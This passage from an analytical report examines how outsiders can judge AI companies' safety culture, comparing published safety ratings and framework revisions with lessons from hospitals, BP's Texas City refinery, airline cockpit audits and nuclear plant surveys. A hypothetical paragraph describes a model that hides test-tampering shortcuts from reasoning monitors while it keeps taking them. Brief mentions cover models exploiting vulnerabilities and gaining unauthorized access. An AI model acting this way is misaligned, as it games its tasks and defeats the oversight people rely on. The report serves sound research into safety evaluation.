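| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | 33% | 10% |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | 20% | 25% |
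| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | 21% | 0% |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | 16% | 50% |

The two overall rankings differ only in the order of Google DeepMind and Meta, which are one percentage point apart in the framework study. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, is 0.9. The correlation between the overall index and the risk-culture criterion is only 0.1, mostly because xAI ties for first among these five on risk culture but comes last in the index. Five companies are far too few to make either number precise, but the raters agree well on which companies are better overall, and the only score meant to measure culture is almost unrelated to that ranking.

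The agreement between SaferAI's and the Future of Life Institute's ratings is also weaker confirmation than it looks. For its frameworks domain, the institute used SaferAI's indicators and consulted the evidence SaferAI had collected, although its own panel did the grading. Both groups also read documents written by the same companies. The second rating adds something because different people made the judgments, but treating the two as independent would count much of the evidence twice.

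The scores are harder to compare than the rankings. Anthropic's framework earned a B- from the Institute's experts but only 34% from SaferAI. SaferAI's percentages are not like school marks, because it deliberately chose a benchmark from industries that have had decades to develop their methods.

Some ratings disagree because they cover different things. A third rating, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, while SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta made more explicit commitments on modelling risks and monitoring released models, whereas Google DeepMind used conditional wording. Google DeepMind does better when raters also count safety research and model cards. On the *Transparency Index*, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, finished in the middle. The Stanford team suspects that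 large companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little incentive to be highly transparent. A company can lead the safety index and be average on the *Transparency Index* because it can publish a great deal about its tests for dangerous capabilities and almost nothing about its training data.

Some raters also have ties to the companies they grade. SaferAI contributed to the safety framework of the Emirati company G42, which then came third in SaferAI's study. Kevin Klyman, who worked on the Transparency Index, began a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had finalized the scores. Both groups disclosed these ties, which reflect how small the field is and are not evidence of unfair scoring.

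### What readers can learn from changes and omissions

Despite these weaknesses, published documents have advantages over a visit. Stelling and colleagues published more than 100,000 words of supporting quotations, reasoning and suggested improvements for their 780 scores, so readers can look up the basis for NVIDIA's 75% and dispute it. Readers cannot check an observer's impression of a meeting in this way. Documents also let one small team assess a dozen companies on the same questions, most of which would not have given the team inside access.

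Comparisons across countries need more care. Four of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index have no published safety framework, and three of those are Chinese. The Institute notes that Chinese companies work under binding rules and government standards, which may partly explain their lack of voluntary commitments, so it gave its experts a summary of the Chinese rules. A missing framework probably reflects worse on Mistral, a French company that promised at a 2024 summit to publish one, than on DeepSeek, which made no such promise.

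None of the twelve frameworks contains a commitment to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference, so all twelve companies scored 0% on that criterion. This omission affects how much a reader should trust a favourable external evaluation in a system card, though it doesn't help to rank the companies.

Documents are most useful when a reader compares versions. Google DeepMind and xAI both revised their frameworks while SaferAI was studying them. In version 2.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind wrote that its safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, "will be updated" through adversarial testing and new threat models. In version 3.0, the safety case "may be updated if deemed necessary". The company also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function" and removed a numerical example of how much a model would have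 to speed up AI research to cross a threshold. In its draft of February 2025, xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately of an imminent threat. By August, it had removed the first commitment and changed the second to something it "may" do.

Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes, but they are cautious about what to infer. A company might improve its internal practice while simplifying the public text, or it might have learned that a threshold was in the wrong place. Weaker wording is moderate evidence of a weaker commitment, and the timing of a change can strengthen that evidence. Anthropic relaxed a requirement for protection against insiders one week before it released Claude Opus 4, a model that had to meet the requirement. The timing would fit a decision to put the launch date ahead of the security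 standard. It would also fit staff rereading the standard because the launch was approaching and finding a clause they had never been able to meet. The published documents can't show which explanation is right, though internal emails probably would.

According to the Future of Life Institute, by the summer of 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally, and some had made a pause depend on what competitors do. Because all four moved in the same direction, competition is a likelier explanation than the culture of any one company. The change still matters to outsiders who had counted those promises as costly signals.

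Not publishing a system card is better evidence than weak wording, because it is something the company did. xAI committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, then released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card. Grok 4's results on cyberattack tests exceeded thresholds in xAI's earlier draft, and the final framework, published the following month, did not contain those thresholds. xAI might not have run the tests, might have disliked the results, or might have finished the work and never written it up. In each case, it launched the model before sharing the results it had publicly committed to share.

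Publishing a card on time is a small safety task, and the public can see whether a company completed it while under pressure to launch. Very little else about how a company handles safety is so visible from outside. A card that arrives a few days late may only reflect slow editing, but that explanation would be less plausible if cards were late whenever a rival had just released something. Punctual cards are much weaker evidence about a company's safety culture than such a pattern would be, since a careless company can also meet a deadline.

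Readers can make such checks over several years, but the underlying documents are a firmer basis for claims about change than the letter grades. Between the last two editions of the safety index, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh, but in the same months the Institute added two indicators, one expert joined the panel, and xAI stopped answering the questionnaire.

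### Admissions against interest

Courts give extra weight to a statement that harms the person who makes it, because people seldom invent such things. AI companies occasionally publish such statements, as Anthropic did when it disclosed the gap in its classifiers. A hypothetical case shows how much a reader could infer from such a statement. Current models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and safety staff can read it for signs of misbehaviour. Suppose that during training a company accidentally penalizes a model whenever this reasoning mentions a shortcut, such as tampering with a test instead of solving the problem. The model might stop mentioning shortcuts but keep taking them, and anyone who monitored only the reasoning would think the problem was shrinking. Suppose the company later publishes an account of the mistake.

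An outsider could hardly have discovered such a mistake. For the account to appear, people at the company would have to notice the error, measure its effect, and approve publication. A company that hides bad news would probably block the account at one of those steps, so the disclosure would count in favour of the culture. It is less clear by how much, since the company might also be using the episode to defend a policy it already preferred. To judge that, an outsider would need to know how long the mistake went unnoticed, whether its discovery delayed anything, and how many similar mistakes the company had kept to itself.

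Companies make other admissions only when asked. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that external testing of a model "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". No other company disclosed how the two were related. The Institute then recommended that OpenAI assess risks before broad internal use, but did not give this advice to the companies that had not disclosed the relationship.

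The recommendation is sensible, but if graders mark companies down for what they reveal, companies could learn to mention fewer of their problems, as with the misplaced penalty in the hypothetical case. The Institute does not seem to have punished OpenAI much, since it ranked the company first for risk assessment. The Stanford scorers avoid the difficulty by giving the point for a disclosure whatever it contains. A rating of safety culture would probably need separate marks for disclosing a problem and for the problem itself.

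### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, made some of these voluntary publications mandatory. Large developers of frontier models must publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a report that summarizes their assessment of catastrophic risk and the part outside evaluators played in it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but not to the public.

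Parts of SB 53 address the conditions that the theory of disclosure depends on. Grossman's apple seller could be vague but could not lie, and the law similarly forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Companies may redact trade secrets and sensitive security details, but as far as those concerns allow, they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, so readers at least know that something is missing. Companies must also justify changes, which should make it easier to tell whether they have learned something or merely lowered their standards.

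A company that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, which is small for a firm of this size, and Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. The penalties may encourage cautious wording, because a company that writes "we may test" instead of "we will test" has made no promise it could break. The law could therefore produce more documents with weaker promises, and readers will find it harder to tell whether cautious wording came from the safety team or the lawyers.

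*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, reviewed the law a year after it passed. It describes a division of labour in which companies, which have most of the technical expertise, design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check the claims. Over that year, risks that had been hypothetical were documented, as models found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorized access to external databases. Basic questions about carrying out the law were still open, including which companies it should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports.

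Singer and colleagues call SB 53 "a critical first step" and want California to build its capacity for evaluation and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. So far, the requirement to publish is further along than the means of checking what companies publish. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar laws. The Illinois law, SB 315, also requires independent audits, which could let someone outside the company compare its published framework with the records behind it.

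## Published safety figures checked against inside observation

Hospitals, refineries, airlines and chemical companies produced safety figures long before AI companies existed, and outsiders have sometimes been able to compare those figures with what happened inside. When the two disagree, someone may have lied, people may have counted different things under one name, or the figures may cover an unrepresentative selection of organizations or events. An auditor needs to know which, because a fine for false reporting may deter lying but will not clarify an ambiguous definition.

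### How honest hospital staff produced incomparable figures

Bacteria that enter the body through a central line, a tube placed in a large vein, can cause a dangerous bloodstream infection. Between 2009 and 2011, more than 200 English intensive care units joined Matching Michigan, a programme to reduce these infections that was modelled on a successful project in Michigan. All the units received the same definitions and had to submit data monthly. Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues (2012) studied how 17 of the units produced their numbers. They observed for about 855 hours and conducted 93 interviews on the units and 29 by telephone.

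The programme expressed infections as a rate per 1,000 catheter-days (days on which a patient had a catheter in). In *What counts?*, a blog post about the study, Dixon-Woods (2013) explains how the units' rates came to mean different things.

Staff had to decide which patients to include. Some units left out low-risk patients, such as those who had a line for a few hours after heart surgery. Others left out unusual patients, such as those with several lines after complex surgery. Two units could give identical care and each have three infections in 1,000 catheter-days, two of them in complex patients. If one unit excluded 100 low-risk days without infections, it would report 3.3 infections per 1,000 catheter-days. If the other excluded the complex patients' 100 days, it would report 1.1.

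A doctor then had to suspect an infection and send samples to a laboratory. Doctors differed in how readily they did this, how many samples they sent and whether they routinely tested the tips of removed catheters. *Variations in catheter-related bloodstream infections rates based on local practices* compares these habits in three intensive care units. The last column of the table is calculated from the study's counts.

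| Unit | Catheter tips tested per 1,000 patient-days | Share of tips testing positive | Positive tips per 1,000 patient-days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 29 | 23% | 6.6 |
| B | 31 | 12% | 3.7 |
| C | 82 | 7% | 5.5 |

Unit C has the lowest share of positive tests but more positive tips per patient-day than unit B, because its staff test many more tips. A unit that rarely tests will find fewer of the infections it has, although a positive tip does not prove that the patient had an infection.

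In Matching Michigan, someone also had to decide whether an infection came from the line. The stricter of the programme's two definitions required the same microorganism to grow in two samples, one from the line and one from elsewhere in the body. Many English laboratories were not equipped for this, so most reported infections relied on the looser definition, which needed one sample and a doctor's judgement. Those doctors usually worked in the unit whose rate was being measured. Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues (2013) point out in *Explaining Matching Michigan* that the Michigan project had asked for rates from infection control staff who were independent of the units.

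Dixon-Woods and colleagues describe the variation as "largely artless rather than artful". They found little or no deliberate manipulation, though staff who manipulated their data would have tried to hide it from the observers. The organizers had also promised to use the data only for learning, so units had less reason to manipulate their rates than if money had depended on them. The Health Foundation, the charity that funded the study, advises policymakers in *Lining Up* (2013) to be cautious about attaching penalties to such figures.

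A stricter definition of infection can make the total harder to interpret when units don't report the information it requires. *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England* covers the first six years of a later national programme, from April 2017 to March 2023. Almost half of the positive blood samples contained bacteria that normally live on the skin and could have contaminated the sample. Staff could count these as infections only if a repeat sample within 48 hours grew the same bacteria. The units reported that information in 478 of 9,895 cases, and 387 of those met the definition. The infection count excluded the other 9,417 cases because the information was missing. Doctors may have been right to dismiss most of them as contamination, but readers can't tell from the total. Only 30% to 38% of units submitted at least six months of data in any year, and those units may not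 be typical.

An AI company that published its number of serious safety incidents would have to decide whether to include models that only its own staff or contractors use, and someone would have to notice each event, investigate it and judge its cause. A company that counts every hour in which a safety filter was off would look worse than one that counts only confirmed harm to a user. If an incident counts only after a full investigation, a company can keep its total low by investigating very little. California's officials could face these differences in counting when they compare the incident reports that SB 53 requires. Test results have the same weakness, since the share of attacks that get past a model's safeguards depends on who attacks, how long they try and who decides whether the answer was dangerous.

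### Hospital figures that held up

Some of the hospital evidence is encouraging. *Explaining Matching Michigan* drew on observations in the same 17 units and two that had not joined the programme, and it reports mostly good hygiene in all 19. Staff consistently washed their hands and routinely used the recommended disinfectant on patients' skin. The low infection rates that many units reported were therefore plausible, even if the exact numbers were not comparable.

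In one unit, the reported figures closely matched what observers saw. Staff there had thought they had no particular problem until they started counting and found a high rate. A senior doctor then had nurses watch every insertion, including his own, and interrupt if they saw a mistake. The rate fell to zero, and the observers found that staff followed the recommended practices very consistently. Five other units also had fairly robust data and reliable practice.

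The remaining 11 units changed little, and the quality of their data varied. Some dismissed a high rate as bad data. Others took a low rate as proof that they had nothing to fix, although their counting was sometimes too inaccurate to support that. Dixon-Woods and colleagues also found that only eight of the 17 units understood that staff were meant to use the programme's checklist during an insertion, and only two consistently used it that way. A unit could truthfully have reported that it had a checklist even if its staff didn't use it as intended, and an AI company could do the same with a pre-launch checklist that its staff fill in after the launch.

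Trends can be more trustworthy than comparisons if an outsider knows how hard people were looking for problems. *Nudge to better care* followed 90 German intensive care units that reported data in both 2006 and 2015. Their median rate of bloodstream infections from central lines fell from 0.8 to 0.2 per 1,000 catheter-days, while their use of blood cultures rose from about 58 to 128 per 1,000 patient-days. More testing should have uncovered more infections, so the decline is unlikely to have come from less testing. An AI company that reports fewer dangerous answers could make the claim much more convincing by also reporting how many conversations it checked each year.

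A single report of zero infections deserves less weight. In any given month, almost two-thirds of the units in Matching Michigan reported none. Suppose a unit has 300 catheter-days a month and infections occur at random. It would have a 64% chance of a month without infections at the programme's final average rate of 1.48 per 1,000 catheter-days, and a 41% chance at twice that rate. The likelihood ratio is only about 1.6, so one clean month would raise an outsider's belief that the unit has the lower rate from 50% to 61%. A clean year would be strong evidence, but only if staff were testing properly.

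The programme's headline result was also accurate but could mislead. Its final rate of 1.48 was close to the 1.4 achieved in Michigan. But units still waiting to join were improving just as quickly as those already taking part, so the organizers could not confidently credit the programme with the improvement. An AI company could make this mistake by crediting a new review process for a fall in successful attacks on its models during a year when every company's models became harder to attack.

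### Texas City and the wrong safety figure

On March 23, 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. At the urging of the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, BP formed and paid for an independent panel to examine its safety culture. The panel, chaired by former US secretary of state James Baker and usually called the Baker Panel, examined all five of BP's American refineries (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007).

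The panel's main distinction was between personal safety and process safety. Personal safety concerns slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which usually hurt one worker at a time. Process safety concerns leaks, corrosion, excessive pressure and equipment failures, which can lead to a fire or explosion that kills many people. BP had mainly used injury rates to judge both, and managers took the improving rates as a sign that the risk of a major accident was under control.

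The mistake can be explained without deceit. BP had improved personal safety, and the panel thought its system for managing it was relatively effective. The published trend was probably an accurate measure of everyday injuries. But holding the handrail does not protect a worker from a corroded pipe, and explosions are so rare that they hardly affect an injury rate until one happens. The injury rate was therefore the wrong measure of explosion risk, and BP's apparent success gave it what the panel called "a false sense of confidence".

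BP also had better information, but it got lost or had little effect. The company tracked some measures of process safety without understanding or accepting what they implied. Staff combined the refineries' data as reports moved up the hierarchy, so the figures that formally reached the head of refining and marketing no longer showed individual refineries. Internal audits focused on whether the required management systems existed, and the same problems turned up in audit after audit. The panel also thought BP's system probably led to underreporting of incidents and near misses, which would have made the remaining figures look better too.

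An outsider could not have judged safety at the refineries from the board's papers alone. From 1999 to 2005, managers sent a board committee annual reports that identified process safety risks and described plans to deal with them. But at the refineries, the panel and its technical consultants found overdue equipment inspections and tolerance of serious departures from safe practice. An auditor of an AI company who read only papers prepared for directors might similarly learn that the company had a plan for securing its models, but not whether anyone had carried it out.

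To look beyond documents, the panel visited the refineries, interviewed workers and managers, held public meetings nearby and had consultants review the equipment and procedures. It also surveyed the workforce about process safety, though the reliability of such a survey depends on whether staff feel free to answer honestly. The panel judged that the Cherry Point refinery in Washington State had a very open and trusting environment, while Texas City, Toledo and Whiting did not. A company-wide injury rate could not have shown this difference between refineries. Similarly, a single score for an AI company could hide the difference between a careful team that tests models and a careless one that runs them internally.

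The panel's findings have limits. Its members knew about the explosion before they started, and they concentrated on deficiencies because their task was to recommend improvements. Their charter barred them from assigning blame, so the fact that they reported no deceit does not clear anyone. They found serious cultural problems at all five refineries, though the explosion happened at only one, and they expected other companies to have similar problems. The findings are good evidence that BP misjudged its risks, but an outsider cannot use them to work out how much more often such problems occur at companies that later have a disaster.

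BP could comment on factual accuracy, but the panel alone decided the final text. This arrangement serves readers much better than one in which the company can remove findings without saying so.

An AI company's equivalent of an injury rate would be a count of frequent, easily recorded events, such as offensive answers, user complaints or wrongly refused requests. A company could improve all of these figures while its controls against a catastrophe deteriorated. Anthropic failed to apply bioweapon filters to some contractor traffic for eleven months, and a count of user complaints would not have revealed that failure. More relevant figures would include how long safeguards were out of action, how many known weaknesses were past their repair deadline, and how often staff testing the controls got around them.

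### Observers in the cockpit

Airlines collect figures on ordinary work before anything goes wrong. In a Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA), trained observers sit behind the pilots on scheduled flights and record the difficulties the pilots meet, the errors they make and how they respond. LOSA began in 1994, when Delta Air Lines asked researchers at the University of Texas to check whether pilots used what they had learned in an intensive course on teamwork. Delta believed the course had improved safety. Observations on 480 of its flights, and later similar studies at other airlines, showed that teamwork in the cockpit differed substantially from teamwork in training, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA) Provides Data on Threats and Errors* (2005).

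Pilots can easily spoil such an audit by flying unusually well while someone watches. Several rules are meant to prevent this. Management and the pilots' organization sponsor the audit together, a crew can refuse an observer without giving a reason, and the observer records no names, dates or flight numbers. The airline promises not to punish anyone for what the observer sees. Most observers are pilots from the same airline, and they interrupt only if they think the flight is in immediate danger. The American aviation regulator's guidance, *Line Operations Safety Audits* (FAA, 2006), also recommends waiting at least a year after a major accident before an audit, because pilots will be too sensitive to observation to behave normally.

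*Defensive Flying for Pilots* (Merritt and Klinect, 2006) summarizes more than 4,500 such flights at 25 airlines. Crews made at least one error on about 80% of flights and about three errors per flight on average. Most errors were minor, such as a missed checklist item, but 19% led directly to what the researchers call an undesired aircraft state, such as a wrong altitude or an unstable approach to landing. At three errors per flight, that is more than one such state for every two flights, on routine trips that would count as uneventful in an accident record.

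Pilots' own reports would miss much of this. Crews either did not detect or did not respond to about 45% of the observed errors. A pilot cannot report an error she never noticed, and she has little reason to report one she thought too trivial to correct. Reporting programmes also ask mainly about adverse events, so they collect little about errors that a crew corrected in time. The gap comes mostly from selection, although fear of punishment can widen it. The FAA treats observers as a complement to pilots' reports and to the data that aircraft record automatically, because each source misses something.

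| Aviation source | What gets into the record | What it tends to miss | AI counterpart |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flight data recorded by the aircraft | Departures from set limits, such as excessive speed | Why the crew acted as it did, and errors it caught early | System logs and automatic monitors |
| Pilots' voluntary reports | Events that a pilot noticed and chose to report | Unnoticed errors and routine shortcuts | Staff incident reports |
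| Trained observers | Everything the observer notices on a sample of flights | Flights outside the sample, and crews that refuse | An outsider who watches ordinary launches |

Observers' counts are not perfectly comparable between airlines either. Observers found errors on 64% of an earlier set of 1,310 American flights. The Flight Safety Foundation later reported that IranAir's first audit found errors on 94% of flights, with up to 20 on one flight. IranAir's crews may have been less careful, but a panel at each airline checks the observations against that airline's own manuals before counting them as errors, so crews with more detailed procedures have more ways to make an error. Common training and a standard form reduce this problem but do not remove it.

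The Flight Safety Foundation reports that crews made an average of 2.1 unintentional errors on flights where they did not knowingly break a procedure, and 3.9 on flights with one deliberate breach, although they faced about the same number of outside difficulties. The breach may not have caused the other errors, since tired or badly led crews might be prone to both. Merritt and Klinect note that frequent deliberate breaches can also mean that an airline has too many procedures. Still, an observer who saw an AI team knowingly skip one required test would have some reason to check its other work more closely.

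Continental Airlines used its 1996 audit to change procedures and train its pilots, then repeated the audit in 2000. A safety director at the airline reported a 70% fall in approaches that did not meet its criteria for a stable descent. This is encouraging, but there was no comparison group, and Continental had taught its pilots the ideas behind the audit before repeating it. Recorded flight data would be a useful check, because the aircraft's instruments record flights whether or not an observer is on board.

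An AI company could try something similar by having trained observers follow a sample of ordinary model launches. They would note every required test that staff skipped or rushed, whether someone noticed, and what happened next. Launches are rarer than flights and take much longer. The FAA recommends at least 50 observations for each type of aircraft, and no AI company launches that many major models in a year, so a company might need to observe smaller decisions too, such as approving a change to a safety filter.

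The promise of confidentiality would be harder to adapt. Airlines do not have to share their results even with the regulator, and they compare themselves with others using anonymous data. The public gets an honest picture of the industry but not of any one company. Because there are only a few leading AI companies, readers might be able to identify them even in anonymous data, and staff would know this. Publishing a grade for each company would give outsiders more of what they want, but it could also lead staff to act cautiously for the observers again, which the no-punishment rule is meant to prevent.

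### A pledge checked against pollution data

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme provides a test of published promises rather than published figures. The main American trade association adopted it in the late 1980s, when the industry's reputation was still suffering from the 1984 Bhopal disaster. Members had to pledge to follow the programme's codes on matters such as preventing pollution, but it had no explicit penalties for members that fell short and did not require outside inspections.

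Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, checked whether members' conduct matched the pledge. They could do this because federal law required factories to report their releases of listed toxic chemicals to a public inventory, whether or not their owners had joined. King and Lenox weighted the chemicals by toxicity and compared each factory's emissions with the level expected for its size and industry.

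Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members of the programme, so part of the gap between members and other companies comes from selection. That would not count against the programme if it had helped members catch up, but they improved no faster than other companies and, if anything, more slowly. This looks worse for the programme because dirtier factories should usually have had more easy improvements available.

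Emissions were falling across the industry in those years, so a member could truthfully publish a declining total alongside its pledge. As with the English hospitals, readers needed to know what was happening elsewhere. King and Lenox attribute the poor result to opportunism: companies could gain the reputation of membership without doing the work. Their data cannot establish what managers intended when they signed, and some may have intended to keep the pledge but then spent the money on something more urgent.

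AI companies' voluntary commitments resemble Responsible Care in its early form, and a company with a poor reputation has an obvious reason to sign them. But the chemical case does not show that AI signatories are worse than other developers, because Responsible Care's members competed under different pressures and many AI companies' commitments now have some legal force. AI has no equivalent of the pollution inventory, so there is no comparable public data on signatories and non-signatories. California collects incident reports, but they go to a state office, so outside researchers cannot yet use them to compare the two groups.

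Even a public register would need some checking from inside the company. Factories supplied their own numbers for the pollution inventory, and many were estimates. An AI company's short register could mean that it had few incidents or that it monitored poorly. To find out which, a regulator would need to send someone to see how the company looks for incidents, or plant a few test incidents and count how many appear in the register.

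## Staff surveys and interviews

Staff who were working on the day of an incident are the people most likely to know that it never reached the register. An outsider can ask them in a survey or interview. The nuclear industry has done this for many years, and researchers have compared the answers with the plants' operating records. Nobody seems to have published a similar comparison for an AI company.

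### Five methods at a nuclear plant

The IAEA assesses the safety culture of nuclear organizations that ask for it. According to the IAEA's *ISCA review mission*, at least two specialists spend two to three weeks on the assessment. They read documents, hand out a questionnaire, run focus groups, interview staff and watch people work. They combine the results into an "image" of the culture and compare it with the agency's standards. The organization receives a detailed report, and the agency usually follows up 18 to 24 months later.

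The IAEA's 2016 guide for organizations that assess themselves uses the same five methods and explains what each can get wrong.

| Method | What it adds | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Document review | How the organization intends to put safety first | Staff may have written the documents mainly to satisfy outsiders |
| Questionnaire | Anonymous views from many people, comparable between departments | The numbers look more precise than they are |
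| Observation | What people do and pay attention to at work | People behave differently when someone watches |
| Focus group | How colleagues discuss a problem, and who defers to whom | Peer pressure and dominant members distort the discussion |
| Interview | The reasoning behind an opinion, and topics the assessors had not thought of | Interviewees are not anonymous and may hold back |

The guide tells assessors to analyse each method separately and to describe what they find before they judge it. For example, they might first record that planners and maintenance supervisors quarrel about deadlines, and later consider what this means for safety. An assessor who judges first will tend to interpret every interview as support for that judgement.

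The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) encourages plant owners to maintain a strong safety culture but does not require one, as the industry critic Dave Lochbaum complained in *NRC and Safety Culture* (2014). The NRC assesses a plant's safety culture itself when performance problems have led to a special inspection. Inspectors look for ten traits from *Safety Culture Common Language* (Keefe, Frahm and colleagues, 2014), including a questioning attitude, leaders' commitment to safety, and an environment where people can raise concerns.

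The NRC's procedure requires assessing each trait with at least two methods, and having at least two assessors collect information independently. The NRC picks the members of focus groups at random, so managers cannot choose who takes part. Assessors also read performance reviews, documents on managers' bonuses and the minutes of budget meetings to see how the plant balances safety against production. When they sit in on conversations, they note on a checklist, for example, whether anyone admitted an error and whether colleagues reacted well.

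In many of the interview questions, assessors ask about an event instead of an opinion. An assessor might ask about a time in the past year when a supervisor stopped work over a safety issue, how the issue was discovered, and whether the interviewee was satisfied with the outcome. Staff at an AI company could answer the same question about a delayed model release. An account of a delay is harder to fake than agreement that safety comes first, because assessors can compare it with what colleagues describe.

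The NRC does not use questionnaires in its own assessments. If a plant has run one, inspectors check whether the questions were leading, whether managers stayed in the room, and whether staff knew who would see the raw answers.

### How answers become a score

In a typical questionnaire, staff rate how far they agree with a series of statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The IAEA's *Safety Culture Perception Survey* gives example results for an invented plant, where 93% of respondents agree at least somewhat with "I feel comfortable intervening to stop unsafe situations", but only 68% with "People openly discuss their mistakes". The second statement is probably more informative, because people tend to describe themselves more favourably than they describe their colleagues.

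Analysts average the answers by topic and department. The invented plant scores 5.42 for leaders' support of safety, which looks fine, but its services department scores 3.68, which leans slightly toward disagreement. Only 24 of the 84 people in that department replied, compared with 65 of 70 in administration.

The response rate across the whole plant was 51%, and the IAEA warns that a rate below 70% can make results less valid. People who are afraid to speak up at work may also avoid the questionnaire. If 80% of respondents at an AI company say they would report a safety problem, the true share among all staff could be anywhere from 56% to 86% with a 70% response rate, and from 40% to 90% with a 50% response rate.

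### Survey scores and plant performance

Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, tested whether safety culture survey scores are related to how well a nuclear plant runs. The study covered 63 American nuclear sites, 97% of those then operating. In the summer of 2010 the organizers invited about 100 randomly chosen people at each site, 6,333 in all. The response rate was 48%, which yielded 2,876 usable questionnaires, about 46 per site. The final version of the questionnaire had 60 statements on nine topics, such as "At this station, nuclear safety takes priority over production goals".

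Morrow and colleagues averaged the answers for each site and correlated the averages with performance in the same year and the next. A negative correlation means that sites with better survey scores had fewer problems. With only 63 sites, correlations of 0.25 or weaker could easily arise by chance.

| Performance measure | Correlation with survey, 2010 | Correlation with survey, 2011 |
| --- | --- | --- |
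| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Inspection findings about spotting and fixing problems | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Human error rate | −0.36 | −0.22 |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27 | −0.45 |
| Level of regulatory oversight | −0.23 | −0.30 |
| Allegations that staff made to the regulator | −0.21 | −0.36 |
| Workplace accident rate | 0.01 | −0.25 |

These are respectable results for social science, but an outsider can learn only a little about one plant from them. If both measures followed a bell curve and had a correlation of 0.37, a plant in the better half for survey scores would have a 62% chance of being in the better half for shutdowns. That is a likelihood ratio of about 1.6, roughly the same as for one month without infections in the hospital example.

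The workplace accident rate was the only measure without a significant link to the survey in either year. This fits the Baker Panel's warning that injury rates are a poor guide to the risk of a major accident.

The same-year figures cannot show whether low survey scores or poor performance came first. Staff answered the survey between June and August, while the performance data covered all of 2010, so an emergency shutdown in March could have lowered the scores in July. The figures for 2011 avoid that problem, but a plant with old equipment and demoralized staff might have low scores and frequent shutdowns for years without either causing the other. Morrow and colleagues do not claim to have shown causation.

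Statements about staff's own responsibility, such as "It is my responsibility to raise nuclear safety concerns", were nearly useless. Agreement with them averaged 6.54 out of 7, and scores on that topic had little relation to most of the performance measures. An AI company could get an equally flattering result by asking its engineers whether they care about safety.

Scores also varied much less between sites than among colleagues at the same site. A calculation from the study's variance figures suggests that differences between sites accounted for only about 6% of the variation in overall scores, and about 2% for willingness to raise concerns. At 2%, a survey would need roughly 100 respondents per site for a reasonably stable average (a reliability of 0.7, a common standard). AI companies may differ more than American nuclear plants, which share a regulator and an industry body that monitors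 them. If they don't, a survey of 30 people from each company could not reliably rank the companies on whether staff feel able to speak up.

### Whether accidents change the answers

Reviews that pool studies from other industries find links of similar strength between a better safety climate and fewer accidents. Morrow and colleagues summarize three, all corrected for measurement error. Christian and colleagues (2009) found a correlation of 0.39 across six studies, and Beus and colleagues (2010) found 0.24 across 11. Clarke (2006) found 0.22 across 25 studies that looked back at past accidents, and 0.35 across six that measured the climate first and counted accidents afterwards.

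Clarke's comparison suggests that survey answers do more than reflect accidents staff remember, although six studies are not many. Beus and colleagues found that injuries predicted an organization's safety climate better than the climate predicted injuries. An AI company might therefore score badly because of a recent embarrassing incident, and a company that never looks for incidents might score well.

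The effect of climate may also be indirect. In a five-year study, Neal and Griffin (2006) found that a better climate predicted more motivated staff, who then behaved more safely. Safer behaviour predicted fewer accidents the following year, but the climate score alone did not predict the accident rate.

### What a questionnaire misses

The safety researcher Frank Guldenmund argued in 2007 that questionnaires capture attitudes but miss culture. Schein's concept of underlying assumptions, the beliefs a group takes for granted, helps explain why. Staff might take for granted that a safety review ends in a launch. Because they have never seen safety conflict with a release date, they might sincerely agree that safety takes priority, and the lab would get a high score because of the assumption that matters most.

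One early result supports Guldenmund. *Surveys of organizational culture and safety culture in nuclear power*, from Brookhaven National Laboratory, reports that at one nuclear plant, a scale designed to measure safety culture failed to distinguish groups that should have differed. This was only one plant, but a scale that fails in this way may be measuring something other than safety culture.

Defenders of questionnaires can reply that an imperfect measure can still predict outcomes, and the results from the 63 sites support them. This reply is good enough for many purposes in nuclear power, where researchers can keep checking scores against shutdowns and inspection findings. It is less convincing for AI companies, which have no agreed equivalent of an unplanned shutdown. Until they do, an outsider cannot know whether a high score predicts anything, so Guldenmund's objection is much harder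 to set aside.

Interviews can get closer than surveys to staff members' underlying assumptions. The IAEA's guide recommends some conversations in which the interviewee chooses the direction and the interviewer notices which subjects the person avoids. Interviews take far more time than surveys, though, and the interviewer's preconceptions can shape what she hears. *I Asked 30,000 People in the Nuclear Industry About Safety Culture*, based on a six-year study of American organizations, combined a questionnaire with interviews of managers and focus groups of other staff. An assessor could use the questionnaire to find a department with an unusual result and then interview its staff about it.

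### The European Union's risk-culture measure

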